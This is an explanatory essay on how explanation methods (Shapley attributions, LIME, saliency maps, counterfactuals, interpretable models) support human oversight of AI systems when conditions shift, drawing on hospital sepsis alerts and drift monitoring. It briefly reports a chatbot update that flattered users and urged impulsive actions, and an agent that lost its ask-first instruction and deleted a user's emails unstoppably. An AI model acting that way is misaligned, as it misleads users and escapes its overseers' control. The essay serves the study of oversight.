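# Explainability as a tool for human oversight of AI systems in changing environments

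## What overseers must do when a system meets conditions nobody foresaw

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned work of monitoring the system and intervening to make harm less likely or less severe. Overseers are the people who do this work, such as a senior radiologist who audits the output of a scan-reading tool, or an engineer who follows the logs of a program that writes code. An explanation is information meant to show a person why a system produced an output or how it behaves in general, and explainability is the degree to which people can give such information about a system. Policymakers and developers often pair oversight with explainability because they hope that overseers who know the reasons behind outputs will catch the bad ones. This is hardest when a system meets conditions that its designers did not foresee, because nobody has told the overseers what to look for.

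Hospitals in the United States went through such a change when COVID-19 arrived in the spring of 2020. Many used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program from Epic Systems that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts before and after the first COVID-19 case. The share of hospital patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported getting too many alerts, and the university paused them in April.

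These numbers do not show what had gone wrong, or whether anything had. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left fewer low-risk patients and so raised the share of patients who set off alerts. But the cancellations cannot explain why the total number of alerts also rose. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been for patients who were very ill. Even accurate alerts could have misled staff, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections and COVID-19 is viral. Michigan's overseers responded to the rise in alerts before its cause was known.

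In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The cutoff score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one system and 37 in another, so the same cutoff would catch a different share of cases in each. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version and more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

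### Why nobody can specify the behaviour in advance

Designers build and test a model on data from before its release, and later conditions can differ from those data in several ways. Let x stand for the inputs (such as a patient's age and blood values) and y for the correct answer (whether the patient develops sepsis). P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x) describes how likely each answer is for a given input. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in P(x) without a change in P(y|x). Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), even if the inputs look the same.

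An automatic check that compares new inputs with old ones can raise an alarm when a model still works and miss a change that makes it fail. Suppose a model correctly estimates the risk of a complication from age alone, at 5% for patients under 65 and 20% for older patients. If the older group grows from 30% to 60% of admissions, P(x) shifts and the check raises an alarm. The overall complication rate rises from 9.5% to 14% and the model flags more people, but its estimate for each patient is as accurate as before. If the age mix instead stays the same and a new treatment halves the risk for older patients, the model overstates their risk by a factor of two. The check raises no alarm because the inputs haven't changed.

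Distribution shift usually means any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it meets in use. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) instead uses "distributional shift" only for a change in P(y|x), and counts covariate shift as a "virtual" form of concept drift. A large covariate shift can be benign or harmful, as *Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes, depending on where it falls relative to the model's decision boundary. For example, a model trained on few older patients may estimate their risk badly, and a shift towards older patients then does harm. Dolin and colleagues describe label shift, in which an outcome becomes more or less common, as influenza does with the seasons, while the patients who have it look the same as before. Confirming concept drift requires correct answers to compare with the model's predictions, and in medicine these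 often come late, cost a lot or never arrive.

Even a new treatment guideline or a switch of laboratory hardware may cause a shift that makes predictions fail, according to *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, which draws on interviews about hospital AI. Vela and colleagues found that performance declined in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites this figure but warns that it cannot be used to predict how many tools in a particular field will degrade. Yet only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited by Dolin and colleagues.

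The way people use a system also changes. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that somebody on board can take over in heavy rain. The plan fails when the car carries only children. A car that pulls over and waits for instructions after a fault needs somebody to notice the fault, and on a delivery run there may be nobody to do so.

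Language models have had the same trouble, and their workings are harder to see. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus (quoted in Willison, 2025). This change in use mattered because flattery does more harm when a user asks about medication than when they ask about a spreadsheet.

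A system can also change while its environment stays the same. Many organisations build on a language model that an outside provider runs, and the provider may retrain, redirect or retire the model without changing its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses the term *product drift* for cases where the provider replaces or removes the model. An audit done before the change then describes a system the organisation no longer uses.

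The norms by which people judge outputs also change with culture and institutions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that AI systems may help shift these norms, because people who deal with them every day may gradually become more accepting of systems that act on their own. These changes are hard to measure. In the experiments of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants who saw the same moral scenario at different times changed their answer 6–20% of the time, and models of their preferences predicted their answers less well as time passed. Some of this is a real change of mind and some is inattention. An overseer who receives a new complaint about an old kind of output likewise has to work out whether it reflects a real change in judgment or inattention.

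An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out many steps, using tools such as a file system or an email account. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures beforehand, because agents are designed to work without step-by-step instructions. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues describe in *Position* (2026) an agent that had been told to ask before acting as it worked through a user's inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the mechanism that condenses it discarded that instruction, and the agent began to delete emails. The user could not stop it remotely.

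Testing makes new kinds of failure less likely to appear, and the rate of decline can be estimated. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) studies the "missing mass", the probability that, after a given number of test sessions, the next one will contain a kind of failure not seen in any earlier session. The study used 5,001 real sessions of coding agents, with a language model helping to sort the failures into 538 categories. The missing mass fell from about 0.15 to somewhat below 0.10 after 3,000 sampled sessions, so the next session still had nearly a one in ten chance of containing a new kind of failure.

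I would not read too much into the exact figure, since it depends on how finely the categories are divided, and the method doesn't account for how serious a failure is. The guarantee also requires testers to draw tasks from the population that the agent will meet after release, or to know how the two populations differ. This condition matters more for changing environments, because an unforeseen change breaks it.

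### Known and unknown unknowns

Many models attach a confidence score to each output, and designers can arrange for low-confidence cases to go to a person. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls errors in those cases "known unknowns" and errors made with high confidence "unknown unknowns". Davey (2017), in *Explainable AI*, an article based on a conversation with the computer scientist Dan Weld, gives an example of an unknown unknown. An image classifier whose training pictures showed only brown and black dogs may report with high confidence that a picture of a white dog shows no dog, so a rule that refers only low-confidence cases to a person would miss the error.

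For oversight, a wider definition of an unknown unknown is more useful, as a kind of failure that the system does not check for and its overseers have not thought to look for. A kind of failure stops being an unknown unknown when someone discovers it. Once someone has found the white dogs, for example, engineers can add such pictures to the test set. Davey reports that Weld expects people who find a failure of this kind to want to know next why the model made the mistake and why it was so confident. Explanations would then be used after the discovery. It is harder to say whether they can also lead to the discovery, because every explanation simplifies, and its designer must decide what to leave out before anyone knows which details will matter.

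### What the work consists of

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, an organisation has to assign people to the work and train them, and a bystander who happens to spot an error does not count as an overseer. Under this definition, oversight succeeds if it makes harms less likely and less severe, so it is not enough for the overseer to find the explanations clear and satisfying.

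Their framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. In the hospital example, the task layer contains a tool that scores head CT scans for bleeding, the radiologists and emergency doctors who use it, and the protocols and IT systems around them. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, safety officers who watch for drift, software that keeps records for them, and the time and lines of communication the hospital provides.

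One person can hold two of these roles. A radiologist who uses the tool, overrides a wrong reading and reports the pattern works in both layers. In other cases, as *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) stresses, the person operating a system may only be a user, and somebody else is assigned to oversee it. With agents, the user becomes an overseer too, because users are asked to approve actions along the way. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the user must then pursue their own goal while judging whether each step towards it is safe.

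Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into levels. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects one patient's report. In systemic oversight, people look across many cases and change the model, the task or the organisation. For example, a designer might track drift over weeks and then retrain the model. At the compliance level, someone such as a hospital's compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts, and may order retraining in response to patient reports.

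What an overseer can find out depends heavily on whether they see individual cases or overall results. A nurse who gets five false alarms in one shift cannot tell whether they are bad luck or part of a change across the whole hospital. A weekly count of alerts can reveal that change, but it doesn't help the nurse decide what to do for a particular patient. Similarly, some explanations account for a single output, while others describe a model's general behaviour. An overseer who has the wrong kind for the decision at hand may be little better off than one with no explanation.

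### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, a distinction that everyday talk of "human oversight" tends to blur. They use "control" for operational measures that take place before or during a system's operation, such as programmed limits and shutdown procedures. Oversight is either a review after the fact or a function of management and governance, and it serves to detect failures, repair them and create incentives against future ones. They also allow for "active" oversight, in which a person watches in real time, but that person can prevent a failure only by using some control. Nobody can usefully watch a car's fuel injection this way, because it works too fast.

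Under this scheme, the real-time level of Gaube and colleagues includes a good deal of control, since overriding an output is a direct operational act. The broader definition, monitoring together with intervention, suits the study of unforeseen conditions better, because an overseer who notices a danger but cannot act on it protects nobody. But the narrower distinction shows why overseers have to deal with unforeseen conditions. Control without human judgment requires somebody to have set limits beforehand, for situations that somebody has imagined. Manheim and Homewood argue that designing controls that limit failures becomes impossible if the context changes or the scope of action is unbounded.

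When a system meets conditions nobody foresaw, oversight depends on people who can tell that something is wrong. The two authors treat the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement of oversight, and they count explainability among the tools that can support it. They also distinguish two reasons why a human reviewer misses a mistake. A reviewer who understands the system may slip, and a second review can catch that. But if reviewers lack the understanding needed to recognise a certain type of failure, adding more reviewers like them achieves little. Explanations are of most interest in this second case.

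### From a signal to an action in time

To prevent harm from a new problem, overseers need a signal of it within their reach. They must notice the signal, diagnose the problem well enough to choose a response, and act before the harm occurs. These steps follow the preconditions that Gaube and colleagues list. Monitoring requires available information, detection and interpretation, while intervention requires an overseer who is able to act and an action that is feasible.

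The probability of getting all the way through is a product:

P(success) = P(signal) × P(noticing, given a signal) × P(diagnosis, given noticing) × P(timely action, given diagnosis)

Each factor is conditional on the steps before it, so the factors can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how the product behaves.

| Case (invented figures) | Signal | Noticing | Diagnosis | Timely action | Success |
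|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.135 |
| Better diagnosis | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | about 0.20 |
| Better noticing and action | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | about 0.35 |
| All three better | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 0.52 |

Comparing the second row with the third is a little unfair, because one improves a single step and the other improves two. Better noticing alone would give about 0.22, hardly more than better diagnosis alone. More importantly, a tool that helps only with diagnosis could not raise success above 0.225, even if it made diagnosis perfect, because 55% of problems never reach the person doing the diagnosing and half of those that do get no timely response. The same tool would be far more useful in an organisation that already notices nearly everything and acts at once.

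Overseers can act without a diagnosis, as Michigan did when it paused its alerts. But a pause also removes any correct warnings the model was giving, and choosing a narrower remedy (a new threshold, a different procedure, a retrained model) requires some idea of the cause. Adding signals can also lower the chance that anybody notices the one that matters, because staff who learn that most alerts are false have reason to pay less attention to the next one. In the 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues, at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the flagged encounters did not involve sepsis.

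Explanations can affect whether overseers notice a problem as well as whether they diagnose it. A change in the reasons behind a model's outputs might alert an overseer before any error is visible. But a plausible explanation for a wrong output might reassure an overseer who would otherwise have looked more closely. In the invented example, if explanations raised the chance of diagnosis from 0.6 to 0.9 but cut the chance of noticing from 0.5 to 0.3, the chance of success would be about 0.12, lower than with no explanations.

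## How explanation methods work and what they leave out

An explanation can help an overseer or falsely reassure them, depending partly on what it measures. Most explanations of predictive models are post hoc, meaning that a separate method computes them for an already trained model. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for people to read directly. Researchers call an explanation of a single output "local" and one of a model's general behaviour "global".

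| Family | What goes in | What the overseer sees | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The model, one case, reference cases | A positive or negative number for each feature | Which features moved this score away from the reference? |
| Saliency map | An image model, one image | A heat map over the image | Which parts of the image affected the output? |
| Counterfactual | The model, one case, a different output | An altered version of the case | What change would have led to that output? |
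| Similar training examples | The model, one case, the training data | Past cases, often with their outcomes | Did the model learn from anything like this? |
| Concept-based explanation | The model's internal activity, often with examples of a concept | A score for an idea such as "fluid in the lungs" | Does the model respond to this concept? |
| Interpretable model | Training data | The model's own rule | How will the model treat any given case? |

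The explanation methods that are most studied differ from those that are most used. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model to classify 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences. Concept-based explanations were a topic in 31% of the papers, feature attribution and saliency maps in 18%, and methods that trace outputs to training data in 2%. But when they asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 71% had used feature attribution, so overseers will probably encounter it first.

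### Dividing a score among features

Feature attribution gives each input feature a share of the credit for an output. In a linear model, the share can be the feature's coefficient multiplied by its value. In more flexible models, the effect of one feature may depend on the others, so the method needs a rule for dividing their combined effect among them.

The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's share is the average amount by which profit rises when they join a group of colleagues. For a model, the features take the place of the employees, and v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are "present". If D is the set of all features, feature i receives

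φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ D∖{i}} [ |S|! (|D| − |S| − 1)! / |D|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set S. The first bracket weights that change by the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose a sepsis model uses only blood lactate (feature 1) and heart rate (feature 2), with v(none) = 0.2, v(1) = 0.5, v(2) = 0.3 and v(both) = 0.8. The explanation has to divide a rise of 0.6 between them. Lactate adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, and averaging the two orders gives it a share of 0.4. Heart rate adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is 0.2, and the two shares sum to 0.6.

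The overseer sees the two shares but not the four values behind them. Lactate alone adds 0.3, and heart rate alone adds 0.1. The other 0.2 appears only when both are present, and the method splits it equally. A different model in which lactate always adds 0.4 and heart rate always adds 0.2 would get the same explanation. But for a new kind of patient, with this lactate level and an ordinary heart rate, the first model would give a score of 0.5 and the second 0.6. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) proposes reporting such joint effects separately for each pair of features, which gives the overseer many more numbers to read.

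Calculating the shares exactly requires the model's output for every possible set of features, and 20 features make more than a million sets. Lundberg and colleagues found a fast exact method for models built from decision trees. For other models, a program called KernelSHAP samples some of the sets and estimates the shares by regression. SHAP is the usual name for Shapley-based explanations of this kind. LIME, another popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on each and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. The coefficients of this linear model, called a surrogate, serve as the explanation. If the original model's output changes erratically near the case, the surrogate will describe it badly.

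### What the score is compared with

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so an explanation method has to substitute a value. The simplest choice is the value from a baseline case, such as an average patient. In the sepsis example, 0.2 would then be the average patient's score. Suppose the overseer instead uses a baseline patient with the same high lactate and an average heart rate, whom the model scores at 0.5. Lactate gets no credit, because both patients have the same level, and heart rate gets all of the rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Lactate's share has fallen from 0.4 to 0 and heart rate's has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, although neither the model nor the patient has changed.

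Both sets of shares are correct, but each explains the prediction relative to a different baseline. For this reason *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to models of physical systems, advises reporting the baseline together with the attribution. Some baselines make little sense. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a linear model uses height, weight and gender, and the baseline sets all three to zero. A man's gender gets a share of 0 if the programmer codes men as 0, but −10 if the programmer codes men as 1, even though the man is the same and the two models are equivalent.

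Choosing a baseline becomes harder when the environment changes, because new patients can be compared with the old population or with each other. A baseline of patients from before a pandemic can show what is unusual about the new patients as a group. A baseline of current patients hides this but better shows how one patient differs from the rest of the ward.

Many tools average over a sample of real cases instead of using a single baseline. The "marginal" version draws replacement values without regard to the known features, so it may run the model on impossible patients, such as a pregnant 80-year-old. The "conditional" version draws only values that fit the known features, but it spreads credit among features that tend to occur together. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found that some versions, including the conditional one, give credit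 to features that the model never uses, so an overseer who wants to know whether a model uses postcodes should avoid the conditional version. Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that it means little to recommend the Shapley value as the only method with certain desirable properties, as is often done, when its many versions give very different results.

The way engineers prepare the data also affects the explanation. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept an income model fixed and grouped age into 12 ranges before computing the explanation. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, compared such changes with random noise, because KernelSHAP and LIME both use sampling and give slightly different results on each run. Across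 120 people, the change in age's share of the explanation exceeded the noise in all six groupings for KernelSHAP, but in only two for LIME, whose results varied more between runs. Grouping also alters the age that the model receives, so part of the change is genuine. The ranking of the features hardly changed in Patel's test, so grouping is less of a concern for someone who reads only their order than for someone who compares the numbers.

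### Heat maps over images

An image contains thousands of pixels, so attribution methods for images usually produce a heat map, called a saliency map. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score for a class. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, where a coarse grid of detected patterns has replaced the pixels.

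These maps should be faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect what produced the output. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines this as marking all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. People cannot judge faithfulness by looking at a map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, did not. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible, although the pattern of positive and negative credit no longer matched the original. Some maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the model.

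*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that some of these results may come from the test tasks more than from the methods. Passing such a test also doesn't prove that a method works. Grad-CAM passed it, but in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) it failed to find the relevant brain regions in tasks where the researchers knew the right answer, while SmoothGrad found them consistently. A hospital would need to test a method on its own kind of scan.

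One way to test whether the model relied on the highlighted regions of a scan is to cover them and see whether the output changes. But a black patch makes the scan unlike anything in the training data, so the patch itself may cause the change.

### Counterfactuals, past cases and concepts

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of a case that would have received a different output. The method searches for such versions, usually ones with small changes. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who would have been accepted with $200 more income. From this, an overseer can see how close the case was to the decision boundary. But a case usually has several counterfactuals, and whoever chooses among them can hide a problem. Martens and colleagues also imagine a lender who tells a woman that she needs a higher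 income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan, but doesn't tell her that the model would have accepted her as a man. An overseer should be able to choose which features to vary.

Other methods explain an output using the training data. Some find training cases that the model represents similarly to the present one, and others estimate how the output would differ if the developers had left a particular case out of training. Such methods could help an overseer judge whether the training data included anything like the present case, which matters when conditions have changed. However, a search for the five nearest cases always returns five, even if none is close, so the overseer has to check the cases or a measure of their distance to see whether any is a real precedent.

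Concept-based explanations relate a model's internal activity to ideas that people use. In one common approach, somebody collects examples with and without a concept, such as X-rays with and without fluid in the lungs. The method finds the pattern of internal activity that separates the two sets, then measures how the output changes as this pattern grows stronger. It can also reveal that a model responds to a text label in the corner of the X-ray, but only if somebody thinks to test for it. Sparse autoencoders break internal activity into recurring components without being given a list of concepts, but a person must still work out what each component represents.

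### A model's reasons are not facts about the world

People easily mistake an explanation of a model for an explanation of the disease or the borrower. Martens and colleagues distinguish why a system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. Similarly, a counterfactual might show that a lower lactate reading would have lowered a patient's sepsis score, but this does not mean that lowering the patient's lactate would prevent sepsis.

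Even a faithful attribution can mislead in this way. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026) describes suppressor variables, which have no statistical relation to the outcome but improve the predictions. Suppose one sensor records a useful signal mixed with noise, and another records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so a faithful attribution marks the noise sensor as important. An overseer might then conclude that the noise is related to the illness.

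This gap between model and world is especially important under concept drift. A feature attribution depends on the model, the case and the reference data, and concept drift may leave all three unchanged. In the earlier example of a new treatment that halves older patients' risk, the explanation for a 70-year-old would be the same before and after the treatment arrived. A doctor who knew about the treatment might still realise that the explanation now gave age too much credit, but she would have to learn about the treatment from another source.

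### From one case to the next, and from one method to another

A local explanation may hold only near the case it describes. According to *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026), the only way, in general, to find out where a post hoc explanation departs from the system's behaviour is to test more cases. Two nearly identical inputs can receive the same prediction but very different explanations. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes this instability as an unavoidable result of approximating a complex function with a simpler one. That seems too strong as a general claim, since the exact method for decision trees involves no such approximation. If an exact explanation changes abruptly, the model's behaviour may also be changing abruptly there, and an overseer would want to know this.

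Different methods also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such conflicts. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against the denial in another. The team also compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. On images, the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP, which ranked larger patches of an image, agreed far more closely, with a correlation of 0.90.

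Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. If a risk score rises steeply with lactate and then levels off, lactate has a gradient near zero but a large Shapley share for a patient whose level is very high. A little more lactate would make almost no difference to that patient's score, but the existing level accounts for much of it. People nonetheless treat both numbers as "importance". When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolve disagreements between methods, 86% of the answers were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing.

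### What some attributions provably cannot show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that more computing power cannot remove some of these limits. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In a complete method, the features' shares add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. In a linear method, if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's share depends only on its own effect.

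Consider an overseer who wants to know whether slightly more lactate would raise or lower a patient's score. Suppose the model uses only lactate, the patient scores 0.8 and the baseline average is 0.3. Completeness then forces lactate's share to be 0.5. But around the patient's own lactate level the score could be rising, falling or flat, and the share would be 0.5 regardless. The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any local behaviour and any share, a flexible enough class of models contains one that has both, because it can make up the difference far away from the case. Any test that relies on the share alone therefore satisfies

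specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here, sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognising a behaviour, such as a falling score, when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of ruling it out when it is absent. Guessing by coin flip gives 0.5 for each, which reaches this limit.

The proof assumes features that vary over a range, some baseline data away from the case, and models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks. It covers the worst case, and real networks might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tried to infer which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. They also cite a proof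 by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that attribution methods can fail to show people how to change a decision when their case lies near the boundary, where such advice would be most useful.

For a question this specific, the overseer can instead change the feature, rerun the model and look at the result. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs can show whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a sensitivity above 90%, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Somebody also has to suspect the watermark before testing for it, so this approach does little to reveal problems that nobody suspects.

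### The critics, and models that people can read

Recent critics disagree about how to respond to these problems. Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, traces the field's disputes to the lack of a causal model of the system in question and wants researchers to focus on discovering such models. Moshkovitz and colleagues think researchers have built methods before deciding what the methods are for. Of the papers they surveyed, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined a goal for explanations and 11% included a user study. Of the practitioners they asked, 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. About three quarters still said that explanations had helped them at least moderately, which is hard to interpret if so many could not check an explanation's quality.

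Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts test and certify a system's outputs than give users post hoc explanations. They argue that a faithful explanation contains too much detail for its reader to absorb, and that making it simple enough to understand makes it misleading. They add that a surrogate model that fully matched the original would leave no black box to explain. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, similarly note that a complete explanation could replace the model.

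This argument is weaker than it seems, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. The shares of 0.4 and 0.2 in the sepsis example are exactly right for the question the formula answers, and they mislead only someone who uses them to answer a different question. Afroogh and colleagues also aim their criticism at explanations meant to win end users' trust. They accept that developers find the same tools useful for debugging, which is closer to what an overseer does when searching for faults.

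An interpretable model's explanation is faithful because it is the model's own rule, such as a short decision tree or a scorecard that adds points for each symptom. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Cynthia Rudin, a leading advocate of such models, prefer them wherever they are feasible. Interpretable models are particularly useful in unforeseen conditions, because an overseer can work out what the model will do with a kind of case that nobody has seen yet. For example, a scorecard that adds two points for fever will also add them for a patient with a new virus.

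*Soft-CAM* (2025) describes a similar design for images, a classifier that produces a map of the evidence as part of its prediction. On medical images, its maps matched doctors' markings about as well as post hoc maps did. The map shows where the evidence is, but the layers that turn pixels into evidence remain hard to interpret.

A simple formula doesn't guarantee a readable model either. Lundberg and colleagues' three medical datasets had 79, 333 and 2,185 features. A person can inspect a linear model with 2,185 coefficients but can't keep them all in mind. An overseer would soon ask for the ten features that mattered most for a given patient, which is a feature attribution again. Advocates can answer that such a model is not interpretable in their sense, because Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve the term for models of human-scale complexity. It then matters how much accuracy a small model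 loses. Tree-based models predicted better than linear ones on all three datasets, but this comparison doesn't show how well more flexible interpretable models would have done.

Lundberg and colleagues also simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, but not linearly. The linear model gave weight to irrelevant features too, so its coefficients described the model accurately but were a poor guide to the outcome. Even so, a large linear model has one advantage over a neural network, which is that the list of ten features would describe it reliably. All the attribution methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover a linear model's local behaviour exactly.

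## Tracking explanations over time to detect change

Each attribution describes one case, but plotting attributions for thousands of cases by date can show an overseer that a model has begun to use its inputs differently or that one input has stopped helping. Because the plot points to a specific input, it may help the overseer diagnose the change as well as notice it.

Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, distinguishes monitoring before and after true outcomes arrive. Until then, overseers can plot only the inputs, the predictions and whatever they can compute from these, after which they can also plot errors.

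### Dividing the error among features

A model's average error can hide a fault that affects few cases. Once outcomes arrive, Lundberg and colleagues instead divide each case's error, or "loss", among the features, using the same Shapley rule that divides a prediction. A feature's share is negative if the feature brought the prediction closer to the truth and positive if it pushed the prediction further away.

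Suppose a model predicts how long operations will take. For one operation, it would predict 100 minutes without knowing the operating room, and it predicts 120 with the room. The operation takes 130 minutes. Including the room reduces the squared error from 900 to 100, so the room's share of the squared error is −800. If a software fault records the wrong room and the model predicts 80 minutes instead, the squared error is 2,500 and the room's share is +1,600. If the fault affects one operation in 50, the average squared error rises by only 48, which normal variation among the other 49 operations can easily hide. The room's average share also rises by 48, but a plot of that share leaves out the variation that other features cause.

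Lundberg and colleagues tried this on four years of hospital records with 2,185 features. They trained a model of procedure length on the first year and treated the next three as a simulated deployment. Partway through, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a typical data-processing bug. The swap was not visible in the total loss, but the plot for the room 6 feature clearly changed when the swap began.

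The plots also exposed two problems that nobody had planted. The error share of the general anaesthesia feature spiked soon after the deployment period began, and the researchers traced this to a temporary configuration fault in the electronic medical records. The feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, lowered the error at first, then became less useful and eventually made predictions worse. This was concept drift, because procedures to treat the condition had changed in length as the technology and staffing changed.

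In both cases the plot showed the researchers where to look, but they had to find the cause by other means. The two problems they hadn't planted are better evidence for the method than the room test, where they knew which of 2,185 plots to open. A hospital that ran a statistical test on every feature, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, would expect about 109 false alarms per round when nothing had changed. A stricter test would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a small fault.

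### Comparing explanations before outcomes arrive

An overseer can't measure a model's errors until outcomes arrive, but can compute attributions for its predictions immediately. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) uses these attributions to build an alarm. The overseer computes attributions for the new cases and for a set of reference cases, which come from the same population as the training data but were not used to train the model. The overseer then trains a second, simpler model to tell from a case's attributions alone which set it came from. The alarm depends on how well this second model sorts cases held out of its training.

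The second model's performance is measured by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random new case as more likely to be new than a random reference case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, which suggests that the main model uses its inputs much as before. An AUC well above 0.5 means that the attributions have changed. Because the second model is linear, its weights show which features' attributions differ most between the two sets. In the sepsis example, a large weight on lactate might lead the overseer to ask whether the laboratory had changed its equipment. However, a linear detector can miss a change that widens the spread of a feature's attributions without changing their average, so the attributions may have changed even when the AUC is near 0.5.

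Comparing attributions rather than inputs helps an overseer avoid unnecessary alarms about changes that the model ignores. For example, if a hospital redesigns a form and the model never uses the field that changed, an alarm on the inputs will go off, but the field's attribution will stay at zero.

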